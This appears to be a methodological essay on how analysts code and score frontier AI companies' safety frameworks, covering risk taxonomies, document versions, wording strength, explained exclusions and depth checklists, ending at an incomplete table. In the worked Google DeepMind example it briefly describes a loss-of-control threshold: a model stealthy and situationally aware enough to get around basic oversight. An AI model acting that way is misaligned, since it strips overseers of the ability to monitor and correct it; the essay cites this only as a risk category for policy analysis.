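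A domain-level figure can hide large differences between subdomains, as the counts from Hung and colleagues show. At least 267 of the 684 federal documents (39%) mention something in the socioeconomic and environmental domain, but almost all of that coverage is of governance failure (267 documents) and competitive dynamics (251). The other four subdomains each appear in 16 to 38 documents. Environmental harm appears in 38, or 6%, so a reader who saw only the domain figure would greatly overestimate how often federal documents deal with it.

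One of those counts, for "governance failure", is doubtful. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which supplied the codes, warns that the language model that did the coding did not understand the term well enough for that result to be reliable. The problem remains without that count, since competitive dynamics alone would put the domain at 37%.

Reporting domain scores beside the narrow figure does not remove its hidden weights. In the cyber example, that figure would still be 91% for one company and 9% for the other. The two remedies therefore work better together, so that the analyst reports a separate score for every domain and states how many categories each one contains.

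### The trade-off between coarse and fine categories

The case for fine categories is that coarse ones hide omissions. A reader who saw a 1 for CBRN in Meta's row would not know that nuclear risks were missing. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* similarly argues that usage policies and laws that seem to agree at level 2 may have little in common at level 4. It also suggests that many taxonomies with fewer than 50 categories should be more detailed.

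But fine categories penalise documents that use general language. One of Google's usage policies prohibits content with "unfair or adverse impacts on people", particularly those related to sensitive or protected characteristics. Some other companies name almost all of the 20 characteristics in AIR 2024. A coder who looks for each one by name would give Google 0/20, although its broad wording might protect someone whose characteristic is missing from another company's list. Accepting the general phrase for all 20 would give Google full marks, and allowing half a point for each would give it 10/20. With a single category for discrimination, the coder would make only one decision.

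AIR 2024 compares government laws and regulations at level 3, because EU and US documents mostly describe risks at about that level of detail, while Chinese ones often go down to level 4. A comparison at level 4 would have favored the Chinese regulations partly because they are written in more detail.

Finer categories also leave coders with more borderline calls. Coding twelve frameworks means filling in 48 cells with 4 categories, 540 with 45, and 3,768 with 314. Each decision may also be harder. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020), two annotators labelled examples from a language dataset with broad and narrow tags. When one annotator applied a broad tag, the other also applied it about 64% of the time, compared with 44% for narrow tags. The gap was smaller after correcting for chance agreement (0.34 for broad tags and 0.29 for narrow ones, where 1 is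 perfect agreement). Labelling language data is a different task from coding safety frameworks, so this is only modest evidence that narrower risk categories would cause more disagreement.

A sensible approach is to split a category where companies' safety frameworks distinguish between the risks in it. Nuclear and biological weapons should have separate entries because Meta and Cohere treat them differently. Separate entries for ten kinds of cyberattack are probably unnecessary if most frameworks mention only cyberattacks in general. An analyst who is unsure should code the narrower categories and combine them afterwards under a published rule.

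## Selecting documents and deciding which passages count

After choosing a list of risks, the analyst has to decide which documents to read. A company may address nuclear risk in its safety framework, in the system card (also called a model card) for a particular model, in its usage policy, or in a document it wrote to comply with a law. The company's coverage score can depend on which of these the analyst reads.

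### Frameworks alone or everything a company publishes

In 2024, SaferAI rated companies on all their public documents, including system cards and research papers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, its later assessment of twelve companies, used only the frameworks.

Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for switching to frameworks alone. A framework is a formal commitment to keep managing risk, whereas a system card or research paper may only record what a company did once. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (testing a model for dangers not listed in advance). If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic still follows it. Reading only frameworks is also fairer to companies that publish little, which have fewer chances to earn credit. Finally, system cards vary in depth, even between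 models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

xAI's treatment of nuclear risk shows the difference that the choice can make. Stelling and colleagues found no measure of radiological or nuclear risk in xAI's August 2025 framework. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), which draws on a wider set of documents, lists instructions in Grok 4's system prompt against helping to develop such weapons. An analyst looking for a specific safeguard against nuclear misuse would therefore find one only in the wider set. But that safeguard belongs to one model, and xAI could leave it out of the next model without breaking any promise in its framework.

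System cards are also inconsistent in how much detail they give. One card in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes questions that experts put to a model about biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Meta's card for Llama 4 mentions expert-designed tests of whether the model could help people attack with weapons, but omits how Meta ran them and what they covered. A coder who gave both companies a 1 would treat very different amounts of evidence as equal.

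When analysts read only frameworks, a company with strong practices and a thin framework scores badly. This approach can also change how companies rank. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, and that their scores give no credit for safety research or system cards.

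Counting only frameworks seems the better default for a coverage figure, because the figure is supposed to show which risks a company has made standing promises about. System cards can have their own column beside the one for usage policies, as long as the analyst labels each entry with the model it describes.

### When a company has two frameworks

Analysts who include only frameworks still have to decide what to score when a company publishes two. Since December 2025, Anthropic has had a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu points out that in the compliance document, Anthropic repeats California's thirty-day rule on material changes almost word for word and adds a promise to publish a changelog. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it more comprehensive.

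That choice was reasonable for 65 criteria about risk management, but it matters for coverage. Anthropic left manipulation out of version 2.2, but according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, the compliance framework has tiers for four categories of systemic risk, and Anthropic added "nascent risk tiers for Harmful Manipulation" in March 2026. The EU lists four risks, so counting one more category raises coverage by 25 percentage points.

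However, an analyst can't just combine the two documents. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026 and added the manipulation tiers on 2 March, so the two were never in force at the same time. The compliance framework that overlapped with version 2.2 was the first one, from December. It probably named manipulation, since the changelog implies that the four categories were already there. But Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the portal that hosted them, so nobody can check, and the accurate entry for that cell is "unknown".

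Commitments can also move from one document to the other. Anthropic dropped its plans for auditing its security programme from version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found the closest remaining text, which was more loosely worded, in the compliance framework and coded the commitment as relocated. Someone reading only the Responsible Scaling Policy would have coded it as removed. To catch such cases, Zhu collected nine companion documents alongside the frameworks. Eight are Anthropic's. The ninth is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 beside its Preparedness Framework, so analysts now have to check more than one document for OpenAI as well.

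Which document to code depends on the question. An analyst who wants to know what California could enforce should code whichever document the company publishes to meet SB 53. One who wants to know everything the company has promised should code each document separately, count a category as covered if any of them covers it, and note which one does. Both analysts should record the date of each version they code, because related documents may be updated at different times. Anthropic revised its compliance framework on 24 July 2026 to match a threshold it had changed in the Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July, so the two documents apparently had different thresholds for sixteen days.

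### Which version of the text

Even a title and version number may not identify a single text. For *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu gathered the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks, a total of 43 files: 31 successive versions, three Korean-language copies of Naver's framework, and nine files that a company had replaced without changing the version label.

Most of the nine replacements were harmless. In one, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and in another, Anthropic removed a line from its table of contents. But Meta made two material changes to a file that it still called version 1.1. It deleted the words "match or" from its description of the models the framework covers, which excluded models that only match the most capable ones. It also changed the risk that would stop it releasing a model from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat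 scenario". Two analysts could therefore quote version 1.1 accurately and disagree about which models it covers.

Zhu kept a copy of each retrievable file and recorded its hash, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Publishing the hash with the score is an easy way for an analyst to let readers confirm that they have the same text.

Openly labelled revisions are a bigger problem because there are so many. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives version numbers for Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks but only titles for the other nine. By September 2026, six of the twelve companies in that December 2025 survey had published a newer version, and Anthropic had done so five times. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links the recent activity to approaching legal deadlines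 in the United States and the EU. Meta's 2026 revision has a new title, and Zhu counted 81 material changes in it, 57 of them additions, so a score of zero that Meta received for a risk in 2025 may no longer be right.

Breadth scores probably go out of date more slowly than depth scores. By Zhu's category counts, only 30 of 480 material changes (6%) were to commitments about which capabilities or risks a company will evaluate, while 194 (40%) were to commitments about thresholds, evaluation methods and what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Analysts still have to check for changes to what a company will evaluate, because a single one can add or remove a whole risk.

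Analysts can't rely on a company's own summary of its changes, which may leave some out. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic promised to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 drops the promise, and Zhu found no mention of this in Anthropic's long public explanation of the revision. Zhu advises anyone who scores frameworks to state which version they scored and to score again after each revision, because an old score "measures a promise the developer no longer makes".

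### How much text to judge at a time

After choosing the right document, the coder needs to know how much of it to judge at once. *Silent Revision* is a useful example because it reports the same finding in units of two sizes.

The smaller unit of analysis is the commitment. Under Zhu's codebook, a passage counts as a commitment if the company is the subject and the verb either expresses a commitment or describes a standing practice in the present tense. For example, Cohere's statement that it "conducts evaluations throughout the model development cycle" counts. Definitions, descriptions of dangers and reports of past tests do not.

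The coder takes two consecutive versions of a framework, finds each commitment from the older one in the newer one, and records whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. The coder then looks for commitments that are new. Twelve pairs of versions produced 710 commitments. A change is material if it affects at least one of six things:

- **Scope:** what the commitment applies to, as when Meta deleted "match or".
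- **Threshold or trigger:** Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by comparison with the pace of AI progress in 2020–2024, and later referred only to "historical rates".
- **Actor:** xAI dropped its commitment to have outside testers try to break its safeguards.
- **Strength of obligation:** Google DeepMind changed "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- **Disclosure:** what the company reveals about its evaluations, and to whom.
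- **Consequence:** for models that reach its "high" risk level, Meta changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Analysts need a separate rule for lists of examples. Zhu treats a list that begins with "including" as part of the commitment's scope, so dropping an item is a material change. Zhu treats a list that begins with "for example", "such as" or "e.g." as only an illustration, so the commitment stands without it. The distinction has a basis in legal drafting, where "including" means that the named items are covered and others may be too.

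A coverage coder can use the same rule. If a company writes, "We will evaluate models for weapons risks, including radiological weapons," it has committed to evaluating for radiological weapons, and the coder gives that category a 1. If it had written "for example, radiological weapons", it would have committed only to evaluating for weapons risks in general, and the coder would need other evidence to give the category a 1.

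The rule can be hard to apply. Google DeepMind's old threshold referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu coded the later wording as weaker, citing the loss of a number. But "2x" was an example, and under the codebook, removing an example is not a material change by itself. A stronger reason for Zhu's coding is that Google DeepMind also removed the fixed 2020–2024 baseline, which was not an example.

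For each material change, the coder then checks whether a reader could have learned of it from the company's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. Of 392 changes in the eight pairs with an account, 118 were silent, meaning that the account did not identify them at all. Another 134 were partially announced, because the company named the commitment or the general area but not what had changed or in which direction. The strict rate of unannounced change counts both groups:

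$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{118 + 134}{392} = \frac{252}{392} \approx 64\%$$

(Coders agreed less often about whether a company had announced a change than about whether the change was material, so the count of materiality is the firmer one.)

Zhu also grouped the changes by section of the framework, which gave 170 units instead of 392. The strict rate fell to 49%, even though the companies' documents and announcements were the same, because a section counted as announced if the company had announced any change in it.

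This lowers the rate. For example, a company might announce one of the five changes to its security section but not the single change to its governance section.

| Unit and rule | Unannounced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 5 of 6 changes | 83% |
| Section, announced if any change is | 1 of 2 sections | 50% |
| Section, unannounced if most changes are | 2 of 2 sections | 100% |

The majority rule in the last row gave 58% in Zhu's data, between the other two results. Zhu describes the commitment rate as what a reader of one commitment experiences and the section rate as what a reader of the whole document experiences. Either can be the right figure to publish, but it needs to include the unit counted, as in "64% of changes" or "49% of sections".

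Coding larger units of text usually raises the score in a coverage study. For example, a chapter on weapons might open by naming chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, then commit the company to testing for only the first two. A coder who judges the whole chapter may mark all four categories as addressed, while a coder who judges each commitment will mark two. Smaller units make it easier to separate promises from background, but they can lose context. "We will test every model for these risks" is a firm commitment, but it doesn't name the risks. Coders should therefore code each commitment and read the surrounding section to find out what phrases like "these risks" refer to.

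### Mentions, acronyms and research categories

In its August 2025 framework, xAI warns that advanced models "could lower the barrier to entry for bad actors" who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a company wrote only that about radiological weapons, perhaps in an introduction, it would score 1 under a codebook that counts any mention but 0 under a definition like Zhu's, because the sentence describes a danger without committing the company to do anything about it.

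The stricter rule suits safety frameworks better, because a company can list a danger without doing anything about it. Passages that only mention a danger are still worth recording under their own code, such as "M" for "mention only", so that a later analyst who prefers the looser rule can turn every M into a 1 without rereading the documents.

xAI does go further than a mention. It writes that its models apply heightened safeguards to requests that could lead to the use of weapons of mass destruction, "including CBRN weapons". That is a commitment, and the acronym names all four types. But xAI's tests and its threshold for releasing a model deal with biological and chemical questions, and Stelling and colleagues criticise the lack of any measure for the other two. xAI also reports having assessed nuclear and radiological misuse and found the risk generally acceptable. Under Zhu's rules that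 earns nothing, because it describes a past test.

On a taxonomy that lists the four CBRN weapon types separately, xAI scores 4/4 if the acronym is enough and 2/4 if each type needs its own test. This problem doesn't arise if the taxonomy has a single entry for CBRN, as do the EU Code and METR's example of a framework based on it, *Safety Security Framework* (2025). A workable rule is to count "CBRN" as covering all four types when it appears in a commitment, unless the company narrows the term elsewhere. The missing tests then lower xAI's score for depth, as they should, but not its score for breadth.

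OpenAI does narrow it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), OpenAI sorts risks into Tracked Categories, which include biological and chemical risk, and Research Categories for further work, which include nuclear and radiological risk and long-range autonomy. On a list with five entries (the four weapon types and cyberattacks), the rule for research categories decides the result:

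- If only tracked risks count, OpenAI covers 3/5, or 60%.
- If research categories earn half a point, it scores 4/5, or 80%.
- If they count in full, it scores 5/5, or 100%.

Experienced analysts can easily confuse tracked categories with research categories. Stelling and colleagues praise OpenAI for dividing autonomy risks into "tracked subcategories" and give long-range autonomy as an example, but the Institute lists long-range autonomy as a research category.

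Companies also use different labels, so a rule based on OpenAI's terms won't work for every framework. Google DeepMind has capability levels for misalignment but calls them "exploratory and intended for illustration only". G42 says it "may also add thresholds for" autonomous operation and advanced manipulation. A better test is whether the company has already committed to act on the risk if a model turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's tracked categories pass this test because a model that crosses a threshold needs safeguards before release. G42's possible future thresholds fail it. Google DeepMind's misalignment levels are harder to classify, and a coder would have to check whether the framework ties a response to them.

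### Firm and discretionary wording

Companies often qualify both which risks they include and what they will do about them. Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will" because they think a framework should let regulators and the public examine a company's plans before a danger appears, and a company that says only that it "may" act has not told them what it plans to do.

Zhu ranks the wording on four levels. "Must", "will", "commit to" and present-tense statements of practice are at the top, followed by "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", then "may", "could" and "consider", and finally "recommend" and "encourage". A move between levels is a material change, even if the rest of the sentence stays the same. For example, xAI promised in February 2025 to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it wrote only that "we may notify" them.

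Ranking present-tense statements among the firmest commitments is debatable. "We test our models for cyber risks" could be a lasting policy or a description of what the company is doing this year. Zhu reads it as a policy because organisations normally write policy documents that way. A coder who disagreed would find fewer firm commitments in frameworks like Cohere's, which has many such sentences.

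A matrix of ones and zeros can't show that a commitment is weakly worded, so analysts need a codebook rule for when "may" leads to a 0. The rule can depend on what the word applies to. If a company evaluates its models for cyber risks and "may" use outside testers, it has addressed cyber risk and only one measure is uncertain, so it should get a 1 for breadth and lose marks for depth. If a company says only that it "may" start monitoring manipulation, as G42 does, it might not address that risk at all and should get a 0.

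### Risks that a company leaves out and explains

The hardest passages to code are those in which a company discusses a risk only to exclude it. Cohere (2025) says it focuses on "real-world risks that are known, measured, or observable". It sets aside autonomy, self-replication, and radiological and nuclear risks because it considers the research on them immature. It adds that research on biological risk has not systematically compared language models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

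SaferAI's first criterion allows for such explanations. Under criterion 1.1.1, a framework should cover the main risks in the literature, which for chatbots are cybersecurity, CBRN, manipulation and loss of control through autonomous AI research. A company that omits some of these risks can still meet this part of the criterion if it scores above 50% on criterion 1.1.2, for justifying exclusions. To score that high, it needs strong reasons based on at least one of the following: academic literature or scientific consensus, its own transparent threat modelling, or validation by named outside experts.

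Cohere scored 10% on both criteria. It refers to the state of research in its explanation, but it argues that the evidence is weak, which doesn't show that the risks are small. G42 scored 25% for its reasons, even though it named METR and SaferAI as the outside experts who helped refine its list. Stelling and colleagues wanted more detail on how the potential impact of each risk, and the difficulty of measuring it, had affected G42's choice of risks. They disclose that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework.

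None of the twelve companies qualified for the exception, which requires a score above 50% for justifying exclusions. OpenAI scored highest, at exactly 50%.

A company can satisfy criterion 1.1.2 without giving any reasons if it covers all the main risks and divides loss of control into more specific parts. Stelling and colleagues write that Google DeepMind is the only company to cover all four areas, and they commend it for dividing loss of control this way, yet it scored 10%. A coder who applied the criterion literally would have given it a much higher score.

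There is a good case for treating an explained exclusion better than silence, because outsiders can check a reason, dispute it and ask the company to reconsider when the evidence changes. If reasons earned nothing, companies would also have an incentive to add a vague sentence about every risk on the analyst's list. But a company that explains why it ignores nuclear risk has no more safeguards against it than a company that never mentions it. Giving both "covered" and "excluded with reasons" a 1 would hide this from anyone who reads only the percentage.

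Analysts can distinguish explained exclusions from omissions by giving them a separate code, such as "E", and publishing a rule for how that code affects the total. If a framework covers four of ten listed categories, excludes three with good reasons and doesn't mention the other three, only the three excluded categories are coded "E".

| Treatment of explained exclusions | Calculation | Coverage |
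|---|---|---|
| Count as not covered | 4/10 | 40% |
| Remove from the list | 4/7 | 57% |
| Count as covered | 7/10 | 70% |

The first row gives the safest headline figure, with the three exclusions reported next to it, as in "40% covered, 30% excluded with reasons". Removing an excluded risk from the list, as in the second row, makes sense only if the risk could not apply to the company, for example because it concerns video and the company's models produce only text. Otherwise the company would again be choosing the risks it is measured against.

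If a coverage study uses SaferAI's exception, its codebook also has to define what counts as a good reason. SaferAI's three kinds of support are a sensible starting point. The date of the reason also matters. Cohere's argument about immature research dates from February 2025, and Cohere had not published a newer version of its framework when Zhu collected the frameworks in 2026.

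## Scoring how deeply each risk is treated

Codes such as "M" for a bare mention and "E" for an explained exclusion mark borderline cases, but frameworks that score a full 1 can still differ widely in how much they commit to. For example, Microsoft's and Naver's frameworks would both get a 1 for biological weapons, although Microsoft's defines four levels of CBRN capability and Naver's, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* summarises it, includes biochemical weapons only as an example of misuse.

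### Ordered scales and checklists

One way to record depth is to give each risk a single grade on an ordered scale. A simple scale has four points:

- **0:** the framework does not mention the risk.
- **1:** it mentions the risk but contains no commitment about it.
- **2:** it commits the company to some action, such as testing.
- **3:** it also sets a threshold and commits the company to a response when a model crosses it.

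AIR 2024 uses a shorter scale of the same kind, with half a point for a brief mention. The coder reads everything in the framework about a risk and picks the grade that fits best. This is quick, but it assumes that companies add these features in a fixed order. A framework that sets a threshold for manipulation but doesn't commit to testing for it doesn't fit any of the four grades.

A checklist avoids that problem by asking separate yes-or-no questions about each risk:

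1. **Named:** does the framework include the risk in its scope?
2. **Threat scenario:** does it describe how the harm would come about?
3. **Threshold:** does it define a level of capability or risk that triggers a response?
4. **Evaluation:** does it commit the company to testing its models for the risk?
5. **Safeguard:** does it commit the company to protective measures once a model crosses the threshold?

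The depth score is the number of yeses out of five, and a reader can see which parts are missing. This checklist takes more work than a scale, because coding twelve frameworks on four risks requires 240 decisions instead of 48.

The total also treats every item as equally important, even though one item depends on another. A framework without a threshold can't have a safeguard tied to one, so a missing threshold costs two points and limits the score to 3/5. Another framework could score 3/5 by naming a risk, setting a threshold and tying a safeguard to that threshold, without promising to test whether a model has crossed it. Analysts should therefore print the five marks beside the total.

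### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues combine the two designs. They scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, which makes 780 pairs of a company and a criterion. Each criterion has a short checklist of what a framework should contain, and the coder uses it to choose one of seven scores:

| Score | How well the framework addresses the criterion |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged, with almost no detail |
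| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Addressed excellently, in comprehensive detail |
| 100% | Meets the highest possible standard |

For every pair, the analysts quote the framework, explain their reasoning and suggest an improvement, writing over 100,000 words in all. A company that disagrees with a score can therefore see which sentence the score is based on.

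The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Many of the analysis criteria concern pairs of thresholds. A *key risk indicator* measures danger, usually through what a model can do, and a *key control indicator* measures how well the company's protections work. A framework should link the two by stating how strong the protections must be once a model reaches a given level of danger. For instance, a company might promise that if a model can help novices make a known pathogen, attempts to get around its safeguards will succeed less than 1% of the time. No company makes a promise that precise, and none scored above 10% on the criterion for such numerical standards for safeguards against misuse.

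Discretionary wording also lowers a score. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down when it changed "will" to "may" in its promise to update its safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" without committing to them, and it received 50% for defining its protections against misuse. On some criteria, a company can make up for vague wording by committing to outside audits, since an auditor can check what the company does.

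Most of these criteria apply to a framework as a whole. A company gets one score for whether it has defined thresholds "for all risks", so a company with a precise threshold for biological weapons and none for loss of control might get a middling score that doesn't reflect how it treats either risk. The scores are useful for comparing companies' risk management, but an analyst can't copy them into a coverage matrix.

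### Findings on risks, thresholds and loss of control

Stelling and colleagues counted the risk domains that each company monitors (two to four in most cases) and also scored how well each company covers the known risks. In their discussion of criterion 1.1.1 (covering the risks in the literature), they give OpenAI 63% and Google DeepMind 43%. Neither number is on the seven-point scale because, as the appendix shows, both are scores for the broader criterion 1.1, which averages 1.1.1 with 1.1.2 (justifying exclusions).

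$$\text{OpenAI: } \frac{75 + 50}{2} = 62.5 \qquad\qquad \text{Google DeepMind: } \frac{75 + 10}{2} = 42.5$$

Both companies score 75% on criterion 1.1.1, so the whole gap between them comes from their scores for justifying exclusions. Unlike the other company, OpenAI does not track manipulation, but it divides the risks of autonomous AI more finely. Because the criterion gives a single grade for breadth and detail, strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

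Companies scored lowest on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet. None scored above 10% for committing to a process that could find them. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA indicates that it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a search designed to find them.

Thresholds are common but vague. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta scored highest for describing thresholds in words, at 50%, partly because they set several levels with different responses. No company scored above 25% for thresholds in numbers, and eight scored 10% or less. A typical threshold refers to "meaningful uplift" (extra help from the model) without defining "meaningful". OpenAI is more specific about AI that improves itself. One of its thresholds is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several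 months.

Companies' risk treatment is weakest in its measures against loss of control. Stelling and colleagues looked for assurance processes, which provide evidence that a model won't cause harm even if it has dangerous abilities. The median score was 6%, compared with 25% for safeguards against misuse. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, for listing properties that a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety but gave no plan for doing so, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches".

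These low scores may reflect the state of the science more than a lack of effort, since nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model is under control.

### Tables of elements and letter grades

METR's survey is simpler. Its December 2025 edition has a table showing which companies' frameworks contain each of nine elements. Eleven of the twelve frameworks include model weight security, meaning protection against theft of the model itself. Nine set out when or how often the company will evaluate its models, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and seven include plans to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. All twelve have some form of accountability and a process for updates. In total, 89 of the table's 108 cells (82%) are marked present, which looks far better than SaferAI's median score of 18%.

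METR and SaferAI agree closely on capability thresholds. The nine companies that METR lists as having them scored 25% or 50% on SaferAI's criterion for describing thresholds in words, and the other three scored 10%. SaferAI's scale also distinguishes among the nine, whereas METR records only whether a company has thresholds.

METR and SaferAI differ on security. METR lists both Amazon and xAI as having model weight security, but SaferAI gave Amazon's security measures 74% and xAI's 0%. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards the company uses, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR and SaferAI also differ on the timing of evaluations. METR's table marks this element as present for OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, but SaferAI scored all three 0%. METR's element includes when a company tests as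 well as how often, whereas SaferAI wanted a commitment to repeat the tests regularly.

METR did not set out to grade frameworks, and the long excerpts with its table of elements make it easy to check. But METR lists threat models in a separate table, so a reader can't tell which elements apply to which risks. A company with a threshold for cyberattacks but none for manipulation would be listed only as having thresholds.

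Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, go in the opposite direction and ask graders to judge whether a framework is any good. Their rubric has seven criteria, made more concrete by 21 indicators:

- **Effectiveness:** credibility (would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?) and robustness (does it account for uncertainty?).
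- **Adherence:** feasibility, compliance, and whether the staff who carry out the framework have the power to do so.
- **Assurance:** transparency and scrutiny by outsiders.

Each framework gets a grade from A to F on each criterion. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion, any further improvement would be marginal, and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework satisfies the core of the criterion but has notable room for improvement, and the company's effort falls just short of matching the stakes. An F means the framework completely fails the criterion.

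Alaga and colleagues suggest collecting grades through surveys, audits with access to confidential information, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade, discuss their reasons and grade again. The paper's sample grades for five frameworks are invented to show the format.

The rubric assesses adequacy directly, which the other two methods mostly do not, and this makes it harder to use. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many criteria are difficult to measure objectively, that graders may struggle to tell six levels apart, and that few people could credibly do the grading. Their criteria, like SaferAI's, apply to a whole framework, so a reader could not tell from a B for credibility whether the company had dealt with manipulation.

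### Coding one framework risk by risk

To measure how deeply a framework treats each risk, an analyst has to apply a scale or checklist to every cell of the matrix. The example here applies the five-part checklist to version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) for each of the EU Code's four specified risks. Version 3.1 is the latest listed on the company's web page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*.

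The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A model that reaches a *critical capability level* may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no mitigations. A *tracked capability level*, new in version 3.1, is a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe.

The codebook for the example needs three rules:

- A threat scenario counts only if the framework describes some of the steps between the model's help and the harm.
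- A threshold that the company calls exploratory counts if the framework ties a response to it.
- A safeguard counts if the company commits to applying protections when a model crosses the threshold, even if it leaves the choice of protections open.

The numbers in brackets are the sections of the framework that support each code.

| EU risk | Named | Scenario | Threshold | Evaluation | Safeguard | Total |
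|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 1 (1.2) | 0 (2.2.1) | 1 (2.2.1) | 1 (1.3.2) | 1 (2.1.2) | 4/5 |
| Cyber offence | 1 (1.2) | 0 (2.2.2) | 1 (2.2.2) | 1 (1.3.2) | 1 (2.1.2) | 4/5 |
| Harmful manipulation | 1 (1.2) | 0 (2.2.3) | 1 (2.2.3) | 1 (1.3.2) | 1 (2.1.2) | 4/5 |
| Loss of control | 1 (3.2.1) | 0 (3.2.1) | 1 (3.2.1) | 1 (1.2, 1.3.2) | 1 (3.1.2) | 4/5 |

**Named.** Section 1.2 lists CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation as domains of misuse. The domain for machine learning research and misalignment includes models that might end up "significantly undermining human control", which is close to the EU's definition of loss of control, though no domain has that title. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) supports the match by putting the company's assessments of AI research and alignment under the heading "Loss of Control".

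**Scenario.** Google DeepMind writes in section 1.3.1 that it has "developed specific scenarios" for every domain, but the framework does not describe them. The CBRN threshold refers to "reference scenarios" and the manipulation threshold to "identified high stakes contexts", but the framework does not say what either of these are. Other companies have published more. xAI set out five concrete steps in the design of a biological or chemical weapon with AI, and Meta described an automated attack that breaks into a company network, then finds and steals data.

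The score for loss of control is the most borderline. Section 3.2.1 describes a model that knows enough about its situation and is stealthy enough to get around basic oversight. The section explains which abilities would be dangerous but not what the model would do with them, so loss of control gets a 0. A more generous coder could give it a 1, which would make it the highest-scoring of the four risks.

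**Threshold.** A model crosses Google DeepMind's CBRN threshold when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The cyber threshold is similar but doesn't specify the attacker. For manipulation, a model must be able to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory, but it counts as a threshold here because the response in section 2.1.2 covers every misuse threshold. Loss of control is marked as having a threshold because of the tracked level in section 3.2.1.

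Google DeepMind scores a 1 for evaluation because it makes a firm general commitment to assess each new frontier model before its first release outside the company, using tests designed to warn that a model is approaching a threshold. It may skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. That exception would matter on a finer scale but doesn't change the score here.

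**Safeguard.** When a model reaches a misuse threshold, a process of developing and testing safeguards "will be applied". External release must wait until an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Section 3.1.2 has a similar process for loss of control and extends it to high-risk uses inside Google.

The framework earns 16 of 20 marks (80%), but the result depends heavily on the three rules. Google DeepMind says its safeguards "may include" measures such as monitoring and user verification, so it has not committed to any particular one. It recommends a security level for each critical threshold but reserves the right to judge that another level is adequate.

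| Change to the codebook | Marks | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16/20 | 80% |
| Exploratory thresholds don't count | 14/20 | 70% |
| Safeguards must be specific | 12/20 | 60% |
| Both changes | 11/20 | 55% |

The first change removes two marks because manipulation loses its safeguard along with its threshold. The stricter safeguard rule already removes every safeguard, so adding the first change to it removes only one more mark, for manipulation's threshold.

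SaferAI scored the previous version, 3.0, more harshly. It gave Google DeepMind 25% for publishing models of how harm could happen, 25% for describing thresholds in words, and 50% for defining safeguards against misuse. On the checklist, the threshold descriptions and the misuse safeguards would each earn full marks just for being included.

The checklist also misses some improvements. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, identifies the new tracked levels and a stronger security standard as progress. Neither changes the CBRN row, because version 3.0 already had a CBRN threshold and one threshold is enough for the mark.

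### How scales can mislead

Analysts usually average scores as if they were measurements. SaferAI's scale has seven unevenly spaced points. Stelling and colleagues placed more of them near the ends because distinguishing no mention from a minimal one takes more precision than distinguishing scores in the middle. That is a sensible reason to give coders a 10% option, but in an average, moving from 25% to 50% counts two and a half times as much as moving from 0% to 10%, and nothing about the frameworks supports that weighting.

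Suppose Framework C treats one risk well and ignores two others, while Framework D treats all three thinly. The last column shows each framework's total as a share of the maximum of 18, with the seven points on SaferAI's scale numbered from 0 to 6 so that every step is the same size.

| Framework | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Risk 3 | Average score | With equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
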